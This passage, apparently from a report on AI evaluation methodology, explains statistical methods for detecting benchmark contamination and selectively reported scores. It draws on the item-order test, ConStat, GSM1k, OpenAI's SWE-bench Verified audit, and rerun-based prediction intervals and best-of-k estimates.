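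Changing the prompt or the scaffold may not remove contamination's effect on the score, because the questions were still in the model's training data. To detect contamination, someone has to examine that data, look for signs that the model memorized the questions, or test the model on different ones.

### Searching for the test in the training data

The most direct check for contamination is to look for long runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. This requires access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have, so readers usually have to trust the developer's own search.

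The method also misses paraphrases, as the Olmo 3 results illustrate, and it can raise false alarms, as *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) points out. The reading test SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a search will find them in almost any training set, whether or not the questions and answers are there.

### The item-order test

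Oren's team designed a contamination test that doesn't need the training data. A benchmark usually comes as a file with its items in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file shouldn't tend to assign it a higher probability than other orders, but a model that memorized the file may.

The team splits the file into blocks of neighbouring items, 50 of them in most of its experiments. For each block i, it computes

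s(i) = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

where p is the probability the model assigns to the whole block of text. It then uses a t-test to check whether the average of s(i) is above zero. Because a clean model should favour neither order, the rate of false alarms is known in advance, which most other detection methods can't offer.

To see how sensitive the test was, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in, each included between 1 and 100 times. Every set included ten or more times gave a p-value below one in ten billion. The three sets included only once gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.48, too high to count as evidence of contamination. In another experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

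The test requires the model's probabilities for a given text, which not every provider supplies. It also requires the items to be in an arbitrary order. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's files fail this condition, for example because similar items sit together. The test detects only verbatim copies of the file, so it would miss a model trained on paraphrases or on the same questions in a different order.

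When the team applied it to four public models and seven benchmarks, only one of the 28 results stood out, a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. Across 28 tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time.

### Do memory tests work on reasoning models?

Other detectors use the probability a model assigns to text. A model tends to assign higher probability to text it trained on than to new text, so an unusually high probability for a test question suggests that the question was in the training data.

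Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors, most of them of this kind, on models they had contaminated themselves. They trained each model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model, and checked whether the detectors could tell those questions from the other half. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen seen question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unseen one, which is 50% for guessing.

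Contamination raised the average score of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 8.8 points. Detection worked moderately well at first, and the best detector, LiRA, reached 89%. The researchers then briefly trained the contaminated model with reinforcement learning on clean questions, a usual step in making a reasoning model. A simple detector based on the model's confidence fell from about 75% to 61%, and with longer training several detectors dropped close to chance.

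Wang's team traced the effect to clipping, which limits how much any one answer can change the model during reinforcement learning. Without clipping, the simple detector lost 2 points instead of 14. Many reinforcement learning methods use clipping, so developers may hide contamination without intending to.

Most of the inflation survived the extra reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues report that 7.1 points remained, but they compared a contaminated model that had the extra training with a clean one that hadn't. When both had it, the gap was 5.0 points. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model, the same comparison gives 6.3 points, down from 7.4 before reinforcement learning. The extra training therefore reduced the inflation much less than it reduced the evidence of contamination.

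In a second experiment, they contaminated finished reasoning models in a final training step. The table shows average scores on the six benchmarks and how well LiRA, again the best of the ten detectors on average, could identify the questions the models had seen in training.

| Model | Score before | Score after | LiRA's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4% | 60.1% | 61% |
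| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% | 57.1% | 52% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5% | 47.3% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8% | 69.2% | 66% |

LiRA also assumes knowledge of what the training data look like, so an outsider would probably do worse. The method likely failed because the models became more confident on the unseen questions too. They seem to have learned ways of solving this kind of problem, in addition to or instead of the particular solutions.

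These experiments cover models of up to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They also leave out the item-order test and every method that compares scores on old and new items. Still, they give good reason not to treat a clean result from a confidence-based detector as evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated.

Researchers have since used other methods, which need similar scrutiny. CoDeC, which *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used to audit its datasets, measures the model's confidence on an item with and without other items from the same dataset in the prompt. The extra items usually raise confidence on unseen data and lower it on memorized data, so CoDeC reports the share of items on which confidence fell. Like the order test, it needs the model's probabilities. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) argues that written-out reasoning can hide memorization,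 because the model presents a memorized answer with plausible working. The paper proposes cutting the reasoning off and comparing the model's answers on the benchmark with its answers on reference data. A sharp drop on the reference data suggests contamination, and the paper reports signs of it in both open and commercial models.

A third approach quizzes the model about the benchmark. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) did this with SARA, a tax-law test, and estimated contamination at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher on the test, 94.9% against 85.7%. This doesn't show that contamination caused the difference, because newer models train on later data and are also more capable, so contamination and scores would rise together even if contamination had no effect on scores.

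### Writing new questions

Testing a model on fresh items avoids the need to find signs that it memorized the test. The best-known example is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). The team hired people to write a new version of GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, without help from language models. They called the new set GSM1k.

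The main danger was that the new problems might be harder. The team asked for the same mix of solution lengths as in GSM8k and discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too, which left 1,205. It then ran several checks:

- Annotators saw five problems, one of them from GSM1k, and tried to pick it out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.1 from GSM8k and 4.4 from GSM1k.
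- Two models trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8k didn't yet exist, did about equally well on both sets.

None of these checks could detect a small difference in difficulty. With 14 people, for instance, the gap in solving speed could easily be due to chance. If anything, GSM1k may be slightly easier. The team discarded every problem on which a second annotator got a different answer, which probably removed some hard problems along with the faulty ones. Several Claude models also scored higher on the new set.

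The largest drops from GSM8k to GSM1k were about 8 points. For a model that scores around 80%, the difference between its scores on the two sets has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance doesn't explain an 8-point drop. Models in the Phi and Mistral families dropped consistently, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

The leading models' training data may still have been contaminated. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop on new problems. It seems unlikely that the company filtered the data carefully for just one model, so they suspect that a strong enough model can solve new arithmetic problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. In that case, contamination inflates the score by almost nothing, because the model could have solved the leaked questions anyway.

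A drop doesn't prove that the test leaked, either. Models that assigned the GSM8k text a higher probability tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the largest drops came from Math-Shepherd, which assigned the text a relatively low probability. Its developers trained it with rewards for correct reasoning steps, which may have passed on information about the solutions. Zhang and colleagues also mention that developers may have collected training problems that resemble the benchmark, or picked the version of the model that scored best on it. Picking the best-scoring version is a form of selection, and testing on fresh items can't distinguish it from a leak.

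### The excess drop

The GSM1k team relied mainly on careful matching to rule out a difference in difficulty. Another way is to measure the difference with other models. Suppose a suspect model scores 80% on a benchmark's old items and 70% on fresh ones, while reference models, which have no known exposure to the benchmark, score 75% and 72%. The fresh items seem to be about 3 points harder, so the excess drop is

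(80 − 70) − (75 − 72) = 7 points

Statisticians call this a difference of differences. All four scores are noisy, and the error bar has to include all of them:

SE² = SE²(suspect, old) + SE²(suspect, fresh) + SE²(reference, old) + SE²(reference, fresh)

The table shows how much this matters with one reference model and 500 items in each set.

| What the error bar includes | Standard error | Excess drop in standard errors |
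|---|---|---|
| Only the suspect's two scores | 2.7 points | 2.6 |
| All four scores, treated as independent | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| All four, allowing for shared items | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| The same, plus real differences between clean models | 4.0 | 1.8 |

The first row overstates the strength of the evidence, and the second understates it because both models answer the same items, so an easy set raises both scores. The third row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' marks on an item. An analyst who has the marks for each item can measure the correlation instead of assuming it.

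The last row allows for differences in how much clean models' scores drop on the fresh items. If their true drops vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, a 7-point excess is no longer significant at the usual level. Estimating this variation requires several reference models.

The reference models may be contaminated too, which makes the excess drop too small. This can hide inflation in the suspect's score but won't usually make a clean model look contaminated. If leaked items raised the reference models' score on the old set by 4 points, those models would have scored 71% on the old items without the leak and 72% on the fresh ones. The fresh items are therefore a point easier, and the suspect's inflation is 11 points, not 7.

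### ConStat

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned this comparison into a general test. They use about 20 reference models plus one that guesses at random, rank their scores on the old and the new items separately, and fit a smooth curve H through the matched ranks. The curve predicts what a clean model should score on the old items, given its score on the new ones. The estimated inflation is

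δ = (score on old items) − H(score on new items)

In the example above, a clean model that scores 70% on fresh items should score about 73% on the old ones. The suspect model scores 80%, so δ is again 7 points. The curve also lets the gap in difficulty change with ability, as it must when scores approach 100%. ConStat computes a p-value by repeatedly resampling both the items and the reference models, so the result reflects differences between clean models as well as noise.

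The new items can be rephrased versions of the old ones, new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same skill. Dekoninck and colleagues compared the first two on 61 small models. They had trained most of the models on the benchmark questions and the rest on rephrased ones. Using new questions, they detected 98% of the contaminated models. Using rephrased questions, they detected 89% of those trained on the original wording, and the estimated inflation in the models they detected was less than half as large as with new questions. A group that only rewords a benchmark before rerunning it will therefore miss much of the inflation.

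In these experiments, the estimates agreed closely with the true inflation (r² = 0.94). The team then tested well-known models of the time and estimated inflation of 8.3 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8k and 6.6 points for Llama-3-70B on ARC, another science test. The order test had not detected contamination for Mistral-7B on GSM8k (p = 0.51). The two results are compatible, since training on paraphrases or similar problems could raise the score without the model memorizing the file.

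Using a different benchmark as the comparison is much riskier. With MathQA as the comparison, ConStat estimated that Phi-2's GSM8k score was inflated by 36 points. But MathQA required an immediate multiple-choice answer, while GSM8k let the model write out its working. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference explains most of the gap, and they didn't find significant inflation for Phi-2 when they used new questions in the GSM8k style.

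ConStat defines contamination by its effect, as performance that doesn't carry over to similar questions. This makes the test harder to evade, because training on paraphrases no longer helps a developer pass. Under this definition, selection can also produce a positive result. The top three small models on a public leaderboard in May 2024 had an estimated inflation of about 9 points on GSM8k, and ConStat suggests that the leaderboard's thousands of entries may be the cause.

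ConStat predates today's reasoning models, and GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote its synthetic questions, would probably find them easy. But ConStat's comparison doesn't depend on the model having a particular kind of memory, so reinforcement learning shouldn't defeat it the way it defeats confidence-based detectors.

### Questions from after the training cutoff

Some tests can draw fresh items from the new competition problems and software bugs that keep appearing. A model can't have trained on items that appeared after its training data end, so a sharp fall in its scores on those items would suggest that the older ones were contaminated. This check needs dated items and an accurate cutoff date, which can be hard to establish if the developer added newer data in later stages of training. Newer items may also be harder, so the check needs reference models too.

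DeepScaleR, one of the small mathematics models described earlier, averaged 6.7 points lower on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one. Such a drop can be a sign of contamination, but its starting model fell by 6.4 points. The difference between the two drops is only 0.3 points, with a standard error of more than 3 points from run noise alone. The comparison can't detect contamination that DeepScaleR inherited from the starting model, because that would affect both models' scores.

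*DDBench* (2026), a test of debugging in distributed systems, looked for memorization by checking whether models did better on older bugs or more popular code, and by comparing their repairs with the official ones. Of 204 successful repairs, 44 shared no line with the official fix. Another 53 were very similar to it, and the researchers read how the models had arrived at each one. They found no strong evidence of memorization, though they note that comparing repairs can't rule it out. A short repair may match the official fix because there is only one sensible way to write it, and a model that has memorized the official fix can still write it differently.

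### When familiarity is a real skill

Training on problems that resemble a benchmark can teach a model something useful, just as a student who works through past exam papers learns some of the subject. In the soft-contamination experiments, training on near-copies of items from MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, also improved scores on HumanEval, a different programming test. But the gain on MuSR didn't carry over to the comparison benchmark.

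Fresh items in the same style don't separate these cases. If a model has learned the format of GSM8k, it will do well on GSM1k too, and the excess drop will be close to zero. That result correctly measures how the model handles similar questions, but measuring mathematical reasoning in general requires a second benchmark from the same field, as the soft-contamination researchers also recommend. A gap between the two benchmarks would still need careful interpretation, as Phi-2's 36 points show.

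### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and gave two reasons.

One was exposure in training. The tasks and their official fixes come from public code repositories. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to make them reproduce details. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number.

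GPT-5 could see the official fix during this questioning and could have given the answer away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. A model could also have learned the fix that GPT-5.2 reproduced from the web framework Django, which now includes it, without seeing the benchmark. That would still give it an advantage on the task. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tries to measure how much a model recalls by having experts grade whether it recalls nothing, the names of the affected files, the logic of the repair, or the actual code and tests. General familiarity with the project might explain knowing the right file, but it is a much weaker explanation for quoting the patch.

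OpenAI's other reason was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as a function with a particular name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. These percentages apply only to the hard tasks reviewed. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model without prior exposure to the hidden tests would probably score at most about 84%, plus any lucky guesses. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

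Faulty tests lower scores and exposure raises them, but exposure helps more when the tests are faulty, because a model may remember details that the task description omits. One task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. These make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so remembering them could have added at most 6.2 points to the model's score. Memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks, and the audit doesn't estimate the overall rate of contamination or how much it inflated the score.

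OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and no model produced a complete official fix. A later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and stops models from looking up the fixes during the test. Models may still have memorized the fixes in training, because the repositories and fixes were public before the evaluated models existed.

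## Which statistical pattern in a rerun points to a selected original?

An exact rerun can reveal a lucky original run, because the luck is unlikely to repeat, but it can't reveal contamination. Even a score that wasn't selected will differ a little from its reruns, so an outside group has to work out how large a gap chance can produce. With results from several benchmarks, the group can also check whether the gaps fit the pattern that selection would cause.

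### Comparing one original score with ten reruns

In the earlier example, a developer published 78% on a 500-item test. This time, the outside group runs the same items ten times with the same configuration and averages 74%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs.

If the original was an ordinary single run, it is just an eleventh draw from the same distribution. Its gap from the average of the other ten varies for two reasons. The original has its own run noise, with variance σ², and the average of n reruns is also uncertain, with variance σ²/n. The two variances add up, so with m for the rerun average and s for the standard deviation of the reruns, the test is

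t = (original − m) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

Here t is 4 / (1.5 × √1.1), or about 2.5. We compare it with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. An ordinary eleventh run would score at least this far above the average about 1.6% of the time.

The same calculation gives a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain one further result with a stated probability. The 95% interval runs from 70.4% to 77.6%, so the original is just outside it. Contini, Spence and Stanley derive such intervals in *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means* for a medical laboratory that wants to predict the average for its next group of patients. Here we use the reruns to predict a past result instead of a future one, but the mathematics is the same.

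The 95% confidence interval for the rerun average, from 72.9% to 75.1%, shows where the true average probably lies, and about half of all ordinary single runs would fall outside it. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to judge the gap by the standard error of the average. That standard error is 1.5/√10, or 0.47 points, which makes the gap look like more than eight standard errors. More reruns make this mistake worse, because the interval shrinks while single runs vary as much as before. With 100 reruns, about 84% of ordinary single runs would fall outside the interval.

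If the developer's score is an average of r runs, the 1 under the square root becomes 1/r. With five runs in that average, the same four-point gap gives a t of 4.9, which is very hard to explain by chance.

The next table shows how far an original score from a single run must exceed the rerun average to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The test is one-sided because selection only raises scores.

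| Reruns | Gap needed, in standard deviations | Gap needed if s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Going from three reruns to ten reduces uncertainty a lot. Beyond ten, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the original run, which nobody can repeat.

### Which noise belongs in the comparison

Item-sampling noise cancels out when the original run and the rerun use the same items, so it should be left out of the comparison. Including the usual standard error of about 2 points for a 500-item test would hide real discrepancies.

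If the rerun uses fresh items, the standard error must also include the noise from the choice of items. In the example, run noise accounts for 2.25 of the roughly 3.85 units of variance in a single run, which leaves 1.6 for the choice of items. If the outside group had run one new set of 500 items ten times, the gap would have a standard error of 2.4 points, so a four-point gap would be only 1.7 standard errors.

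*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a report on tests of small coding agents, shows how much the verdict can depend on whether a test accounts for run noise alone or also for the choice of repositories. One agent beat the baseline by 4.1 points on 128 tasks from 19 code repositories. Against run noise alone, the gain was 2.9 standard deviations. When the test also accounted for the choice of repositories, the one-sided p-value was 0.04, above the report's limit of 0.025. The two agents very probably differ on those 128 tasks, but the gain may not carry over to other repositories. The first test, which treats the tasks as fixed, is the right one for finding out whether a developer published a lucky run.

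The estimate of run noise is uncertain. With ten reruns and a measured standard deviation of 1.5, the true value could easily be from 1.0 to 2.7. Wang warns that the spread of a few total scores can be quite inaccurate and recommends using the results on individual questions. If the model solves a question in a share p of n reruns, that question adds p(1−p) × n/(n−1) to the variance of the number solved. Summing this over all N questions and dividing by N² gives the variance of the score. This estimate is much steadier than one from ten totals, but it assumes that results on different questions are independent within a run, which isn't true during a tool outage.

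The t test also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Turan et al., 2026) found that scores from repeated runs can be skewed or heavy-tailed. It recommends reproducing the whole distribution of results instead of a single number. Ranking the scores avoids the t test's assumption. If the original and the n reruns all come from the same distribution, whatever its shape, the original has a 1/(n+1) probability of scoring highest. An original that beats all of ten reruns therefore has a p-value of 9%, and reaching 5% takes 19 reruns.

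A standard deviation measured from one team's reruns, however accurate, leaves out variation between teams. In *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026), many students independently implemented the same protocol for testing language models on tables of data. For a typical classification task, the models' measured error rate varied between students by about 13% of its value. For a model that scores 74%, and so has a 26% error rate, the same relative spread would be 3.5 points, more than twice the run noise in the example. Professional evaluators are probably more consistent than students, but a four-point gap between two teams is still less surprising than the t test suggests.

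An original score inside the prediction interval may still have been selected. On a 30-item test with 6.5 points of run noise, the 95% interval after five reruns extends about 20 points either side of their average. Publishing the best of five runs adds only 7.5 points, so this check would almost never detect it. Psychologists had a similar dispute about replications, their equivalent of reruns. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, proposed these intervals to test whether a replication differs from the original by more than chance. *Realistic Expectations for Replications* objected that expecting too little of a replication is as bad as expecting too much. Both concerns apply to AI evaluations, where ignoring run noise leads to false accusations of selection and very noisy reruns rarely reveal it.

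### The percentile of a best-of-k score

The t test tests whether the original could be an ordinary run. A more specific check is whether it looks like the best of several runs.

Let u be the percentile of the original, meaning the share of the rerun distribution that lies below it. An ordinary run is equally likely to land at any percentile. If the developer made k runs and published the highest, the original is below percentile u only when all k runs are, so

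P(U ≤ u) = u^k

The median result for the best of five runs is at the 87th percentile, compared with the 50th for a single run. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) applies the same reasoning to a researcher who tries an algorithm on many datasets and reports one. If the algorithm offers no real improvement, the probability that at least one of 20 datasets passes a 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

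A little more algebra turns this into an estimate of k, although it is a derivation from order statistics and not an established test. Suppose the outside group reruns b independent benchmarks and the developer made the same number of runs on each. The probability density of a percentile u is k × u^(k−1), so the log-likelihood of all the percentiles is

b × ln k + (k − 1) × Σ ln u

Setting the slope to zero gives

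k = −b / Σ ln u

Suppose the original scores on eight benchmarks are at the 94th, 80th, 99th, 60th, 90th, 85th, 97th and 70th percentiles of their rerun distributions. The logarithms of these percentiles, written as fractions, add up to −1.46, so the estimate of k is 8/1.46, or about 5.5. Only two of the scores would be significant separately, but if all eight were ordinary single runs, percentiles this high would come up about one time in 7,000.

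The estimate of k is much less certain than the conclusion that k exceeds one. Twice k times the sum of −ln u follows a chi-squared distribution with 2b degrees of freedom, which gives a 95% interval from 2.4 to 9.9. With few benchmarks, the estimate also tends to be slightly too high, and multiplying it by (b−1)/b removes this bias and gives 4.8.

The next table shows how often the percentile test detects best-of-k reporting at the 5% significance level, assuming the rerun distributions are known exactly.

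| Benchmarks | Best of 2 | Best of 3 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 4 | 29% | 59% | 91% | over 99% |
| 8 | 54% | 91% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20 | 92% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

With one benchmark, even unlimited reruns would miss best-of-five reporting more than three quarters of the time. Spreading the same effort over eight benchmarks detects such selection far more often, but still misses best-of-two reporting almost half the time.

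The outside group has to estimate the percentiles. With ten reruns, it can take u from the t distribution, which keeps false alarms at 5% if scores follow a bell curve. Ranking the original among the reruns is riskier, because an original that beats all ten gets a percentile of 100%. The logarithm of 100% is zero, and a few such zeros push the estimate of k towards infinity. On small tests, many runs tie, and a reasonable fix is to count half the ties as below the original.

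The biggest weakness is that causes other than selection can also produce a high estimate of k. If a difference in settings lowered every rerun score by one standard deviation, unselected original scores would give an estimate of about 3. Selection and a settings difference would produce slightly different spreads of percentiles, but telling them apart would take far more than eight benchmarks.

A reported score can be the best of several runs even if nobody chose it for that reason. *Reading Between the Citations* (2026), a paper on mapping the claims in scientific literature, gives p-values of 0.070, 0.022 and 0.180 for three runs of one comparison. Its reported result comes from the second run, the only significant one, which was chosen because it agreed best with the other two. An outside group would see the most favourable of three results and might suspect cherry-picking. Readers can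 judge for themselves only because the paper published all three p-values and its rule for choosing among the runs.

### Could the 78% be the best of five?

A score selected as the best of several runs should be above the rerun average, but only by an amount that selection could plausibly produce. In the example, the original score of 78% is 2.7 standard deviations above the rerun average. The best of five runs would be only 1.16 standard deviations above that average on average, at about 75.7%, and would reach 78% only about 2% of the time.

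Solving for k instead gives about 260 runs. The 95% interval is 7 to 960, so this estimate is very imprecise, but few developers would run a 500-item test hundreds of times to gain four points.

These figures treat the average and standard deviation of the ten reruns as exact. Allowing for their uncertainty, the best of five runs would reach 78% about 7% of the time. The t test correctly flags the original score as unusual, but a score that high is several times more likely from the best of five runs than from an ordinary single run.

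For a gap this large on one benchmark, a difference in configuration is a better first guess than best-of-five reporting. If the developer's configuration scored 3 points higher than the outside group's, a single run would reach 78% about a quarter of the time. Different scaffolds and settings often produce differences of that size. A gap of 1.7 points would fit best-of-five reporting much better, but ten reruns couldn't distinguish a gap that small from noise.

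### Do the gaps mostly point one way?

Selection only raises original scores, so most reruns of selected scores should come out lower. The simplest check is to count how many originals exceed the median of their reruns. An unselected original is equally likely to be above or below that median, so all eight originals on eight benchmarks would be above it once in 256 times. If the developer published the best of five runs on every benchmark, this would happen 78% of the time. The check needs only the original score and the median rerun score for each benchmark, but if the developer published the better of two runs, all eight originals would exceed their medians just 10% of the time.

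Psychology replications show such a pattern. In a project that repeated about 100 published studies, the average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Simply Statistics' *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science* (2015) calculated a 95% prediction interval for each replication. Only 72% of the replication effects fell inside their intervals, and all but two of the rest fell below. Chance alone would have put about 5% outside, split evenly between above and below.

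A lopsided pattern can also appear when nobody hid results. Van Aert and van Assen (2017) stress in *Examining reproducibility in psychology* that if replicators choose studies because they were statistically significant, the originals will overestimate the true effects on average, even if every study was published. Likewise, an outside group that reruns only record-breaking AI scores will see most of them fall, because its own selection favored lucky ones. The group should choose which scores to rerun without considering how high they are.

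Rerunning a whole leaderboard on fresh items can help show whether teams selected their results. Xu and colleagues point out that ranking noisy scores inflates those near the top and deflates those near the bottom. If every team submitted one unselected result, a rerun on equally difficult items should lower the top scores and raise the bottom ones, leaving the average unchanged. If many teams submitted their best of several results, the average should fall too.

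### Are the gaps larger on noisier benchmarks?

Reporting the best of k runs inflates a score by c(k) times the run-to-run noise. For a given k, a graph of the gap between original and rerun scores against that noise should therefore show a straight line through zero. A difference in settings that lowered every rerun score by two points would instead give a flat line at two.

The gaps between original and rerun scores need to keep their signs when they are averaged. Even without selection, noisier tests produce larger gaps in both directions, so the average *size* of the gap rises with noise in any set of reruns. The average signed gap should stay near zero if there was no selection.

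One way to run the test is to divide each gap by that benchmark's standard deviation and average the results. For eight unselected original scores, each compared with ten reruns, this average should be zero, with a standard error of 0.37. If each original were instead the best of five runs, the average should be 1.16, about three standard errors above zero.

*Contain, Conform, Compare* provides a small example with a known amount of selection. The researchers screened several variants of a coding agent and sent the leader to a separate confirmation test. They calculated that the leader of five equally good variants would beat the baseline by an average of 2.4 points, and the leader of two by 1.2. The formula predicts almost the same ratio, 1.16 to 0.56. An outside group that reran the screening test on the winner should expect a drop of about the calculated size, even though nobody misreported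 anything.

If a developer used the test items to make the selection, for example by tuning prompts on them, the relevant noise includes the choice of items, and the gap between the original score and the rerun appears only on fresh items. Xu and colleagues derive a rule that inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. Under that rule, cutting the inflation of the SWE-bench Verified leaders from 0.9 points to 0.5 would take roughly 1,600 tasks instead of 500.

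A link between a benchmark's noise and the gap between its original and rerun scores can also arise without selection. Tests with many steps tend to be noisy, and they also depend heavily on the scaffold, which is hard for outsiders to copy. Comparing benchmarks of the same type, such as short and long mathematics tests, is therefore safer.

### Do headline results fall further than minor ones?

Developers have more reason to select favorable scores for a launch announcement than for an appendix. If they do, the headline results should fall further in a rerun than the secondary ones. The outside group can divide each gap by its benchmark's noise, as before, and compare the averages for the two sets of results. Eight results can be split into two sets of four in 70 ways, so if all four headline gaps are larger than all four secondary ones, the p-value is 1/70, or 1.4%. The group should decide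 which results count as headlines before it sees the reruns, so that it can't choose the split that looks worst for the developer.

A table that compares a new model with its rivals offers a similar check. Developers have much more reason to search hard for good settings for their own model than for the others. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) collected published results for models that learn from networks of linked data. It found that 67.1% of the papers included at least one result that was significantly worse than one another paper had already recorded with the same method. Many of those papers therefore understated how well their baselines could perform.

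That percentage may overstate the problem, because a paper with ten baseline results will have at least one weak one 65% of the time even if only one result in ten is weak. On the worst dataset, 29.6% of individual results were below the recorded value. The recorded values are also partly selected, because they come from whichever earlier paper did better, and some of those papers were lucky. Still, a rerun of only the new model would miss weak baselines, so the outside group should also rerun the baselines and check whether their scores rise while the new model's score falls.

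Headline benchmarks may also differ from the rest in ways unrelated to selection. They are often newer and involve more tools, so an outside group is more likely to misconfigure them.

### Do scores bunch just above a rival's?

Beating the previous best result is valuable. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) reports that often more than 30% of papers at major AI conferences claim state-of-the-art performance in their abstracts. A researcher who is half a point behind a rival has a strong reason to run the test again, and a reason to stop once half a point ahead.

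Suppose a model averages 74% on a test, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, and its developer repeats the test until the model beats a rival's score of 75%. This takes four runs on average. The published score averages 75.9%, and half the time it is within 0.7 points of the rival's. Over many such releases, published scores would cluster just above the rivals' scores, with few just below.

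Social scientists look for this kind of pile-up with the *caliper test*, which Gerber and Malhotra introduced in 2008. They count the p-values just below and just above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Without selection, the two counts should be about equal in a narrow enough band. As *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) explains, a clear excess just below the threshold suggests that researchers are selecting results there, but the test doesn't measure the total bias.

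For AI scores, the analyst would take releases that scored within, say, one point of the best rival at the time and count how many were above it and how many below. If 15 of 20 were above, the one-sided p-value would be 2%. The 13 record scores on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 can't be used for this test, because a record beats the previous best by definition, so the count leaves out near misses.

Near misses could also be scarce for reasons unrelated to repeated runs. A company may delay a model that falls just short and keep training it, or leave out the benchmark it lost on. Leaving out benchmarks is selective reporting too, but it doesn't inflate the remaining scores the way repeated runs do. Reruns can help distinguish these explanations, because if developers repeated runs only until they got ahead, scores just above a rival's should fall further in reruns than scores far from any rival's.

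### When the developer chooses which benchmarks to show

A developer could publish only the benchmarks on which its model did well, while honestly reporting every run on them. Rerunning those benchmarks would confirm the scores, but the published results would still make the model look better overall than it is.

Komiyama and Maehara studied a reporter who tests a new machine-learning algorithm on many datasets and publishes the results that favour it. Requiring results on more datasets doesn't prevent this trick and can make it easier. If the algorithm is no better than its rival overall, the better half of its results will average about 0.8 standard deviations above zero. With ten published results, an average of 0.52 standard deviations is enough for significance in the usual test.

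One remedy is to calculate a stricter p-value on the assumption that the reporter picked the best results available. This requires the number of datasets the reporter tried, which outsiders rarely know, and it rejects many real improvements.

The researchers prefer to use an *inspector* who, after publication, draws new datasets at random from the same population and compares their average result with the published average. In one experiment on 66 datasets, they compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with gradient boosting, which usually predicts better. By picking the five most favourable datasets, they could claim with a p-value of 0.0026 that logistic regression was better. An inspector who drew five datasets at random detected the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials. However, picking five datasets out of 66 is extreme selection, and milder selection would be harder to detect.

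When only one result is published and the inspector draws n new ones, the inspector's t test is identical to the prediction-interval test above. With several published results, the t test also uses their spread, which is usually too small because the selected results are all similarly high.

The inspector's test assumes that the published and new results follow the same bell curve, with the same true average and spread. This is much more plausible for repeated runs of one benchmark than for a mix of benchmarks, because a mathematics test and a customer-service test aren't random draws from a natural population. An inspector could still choose benchmarks at random from a list fixed in advance, such as all the benchmarks the developer reported for its previous model.

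### Combining a selected original with a rerun

If an outside group suspects selection and wants the best estimate of the true score, averaging the original score with the rerun brings back part of the inflation.

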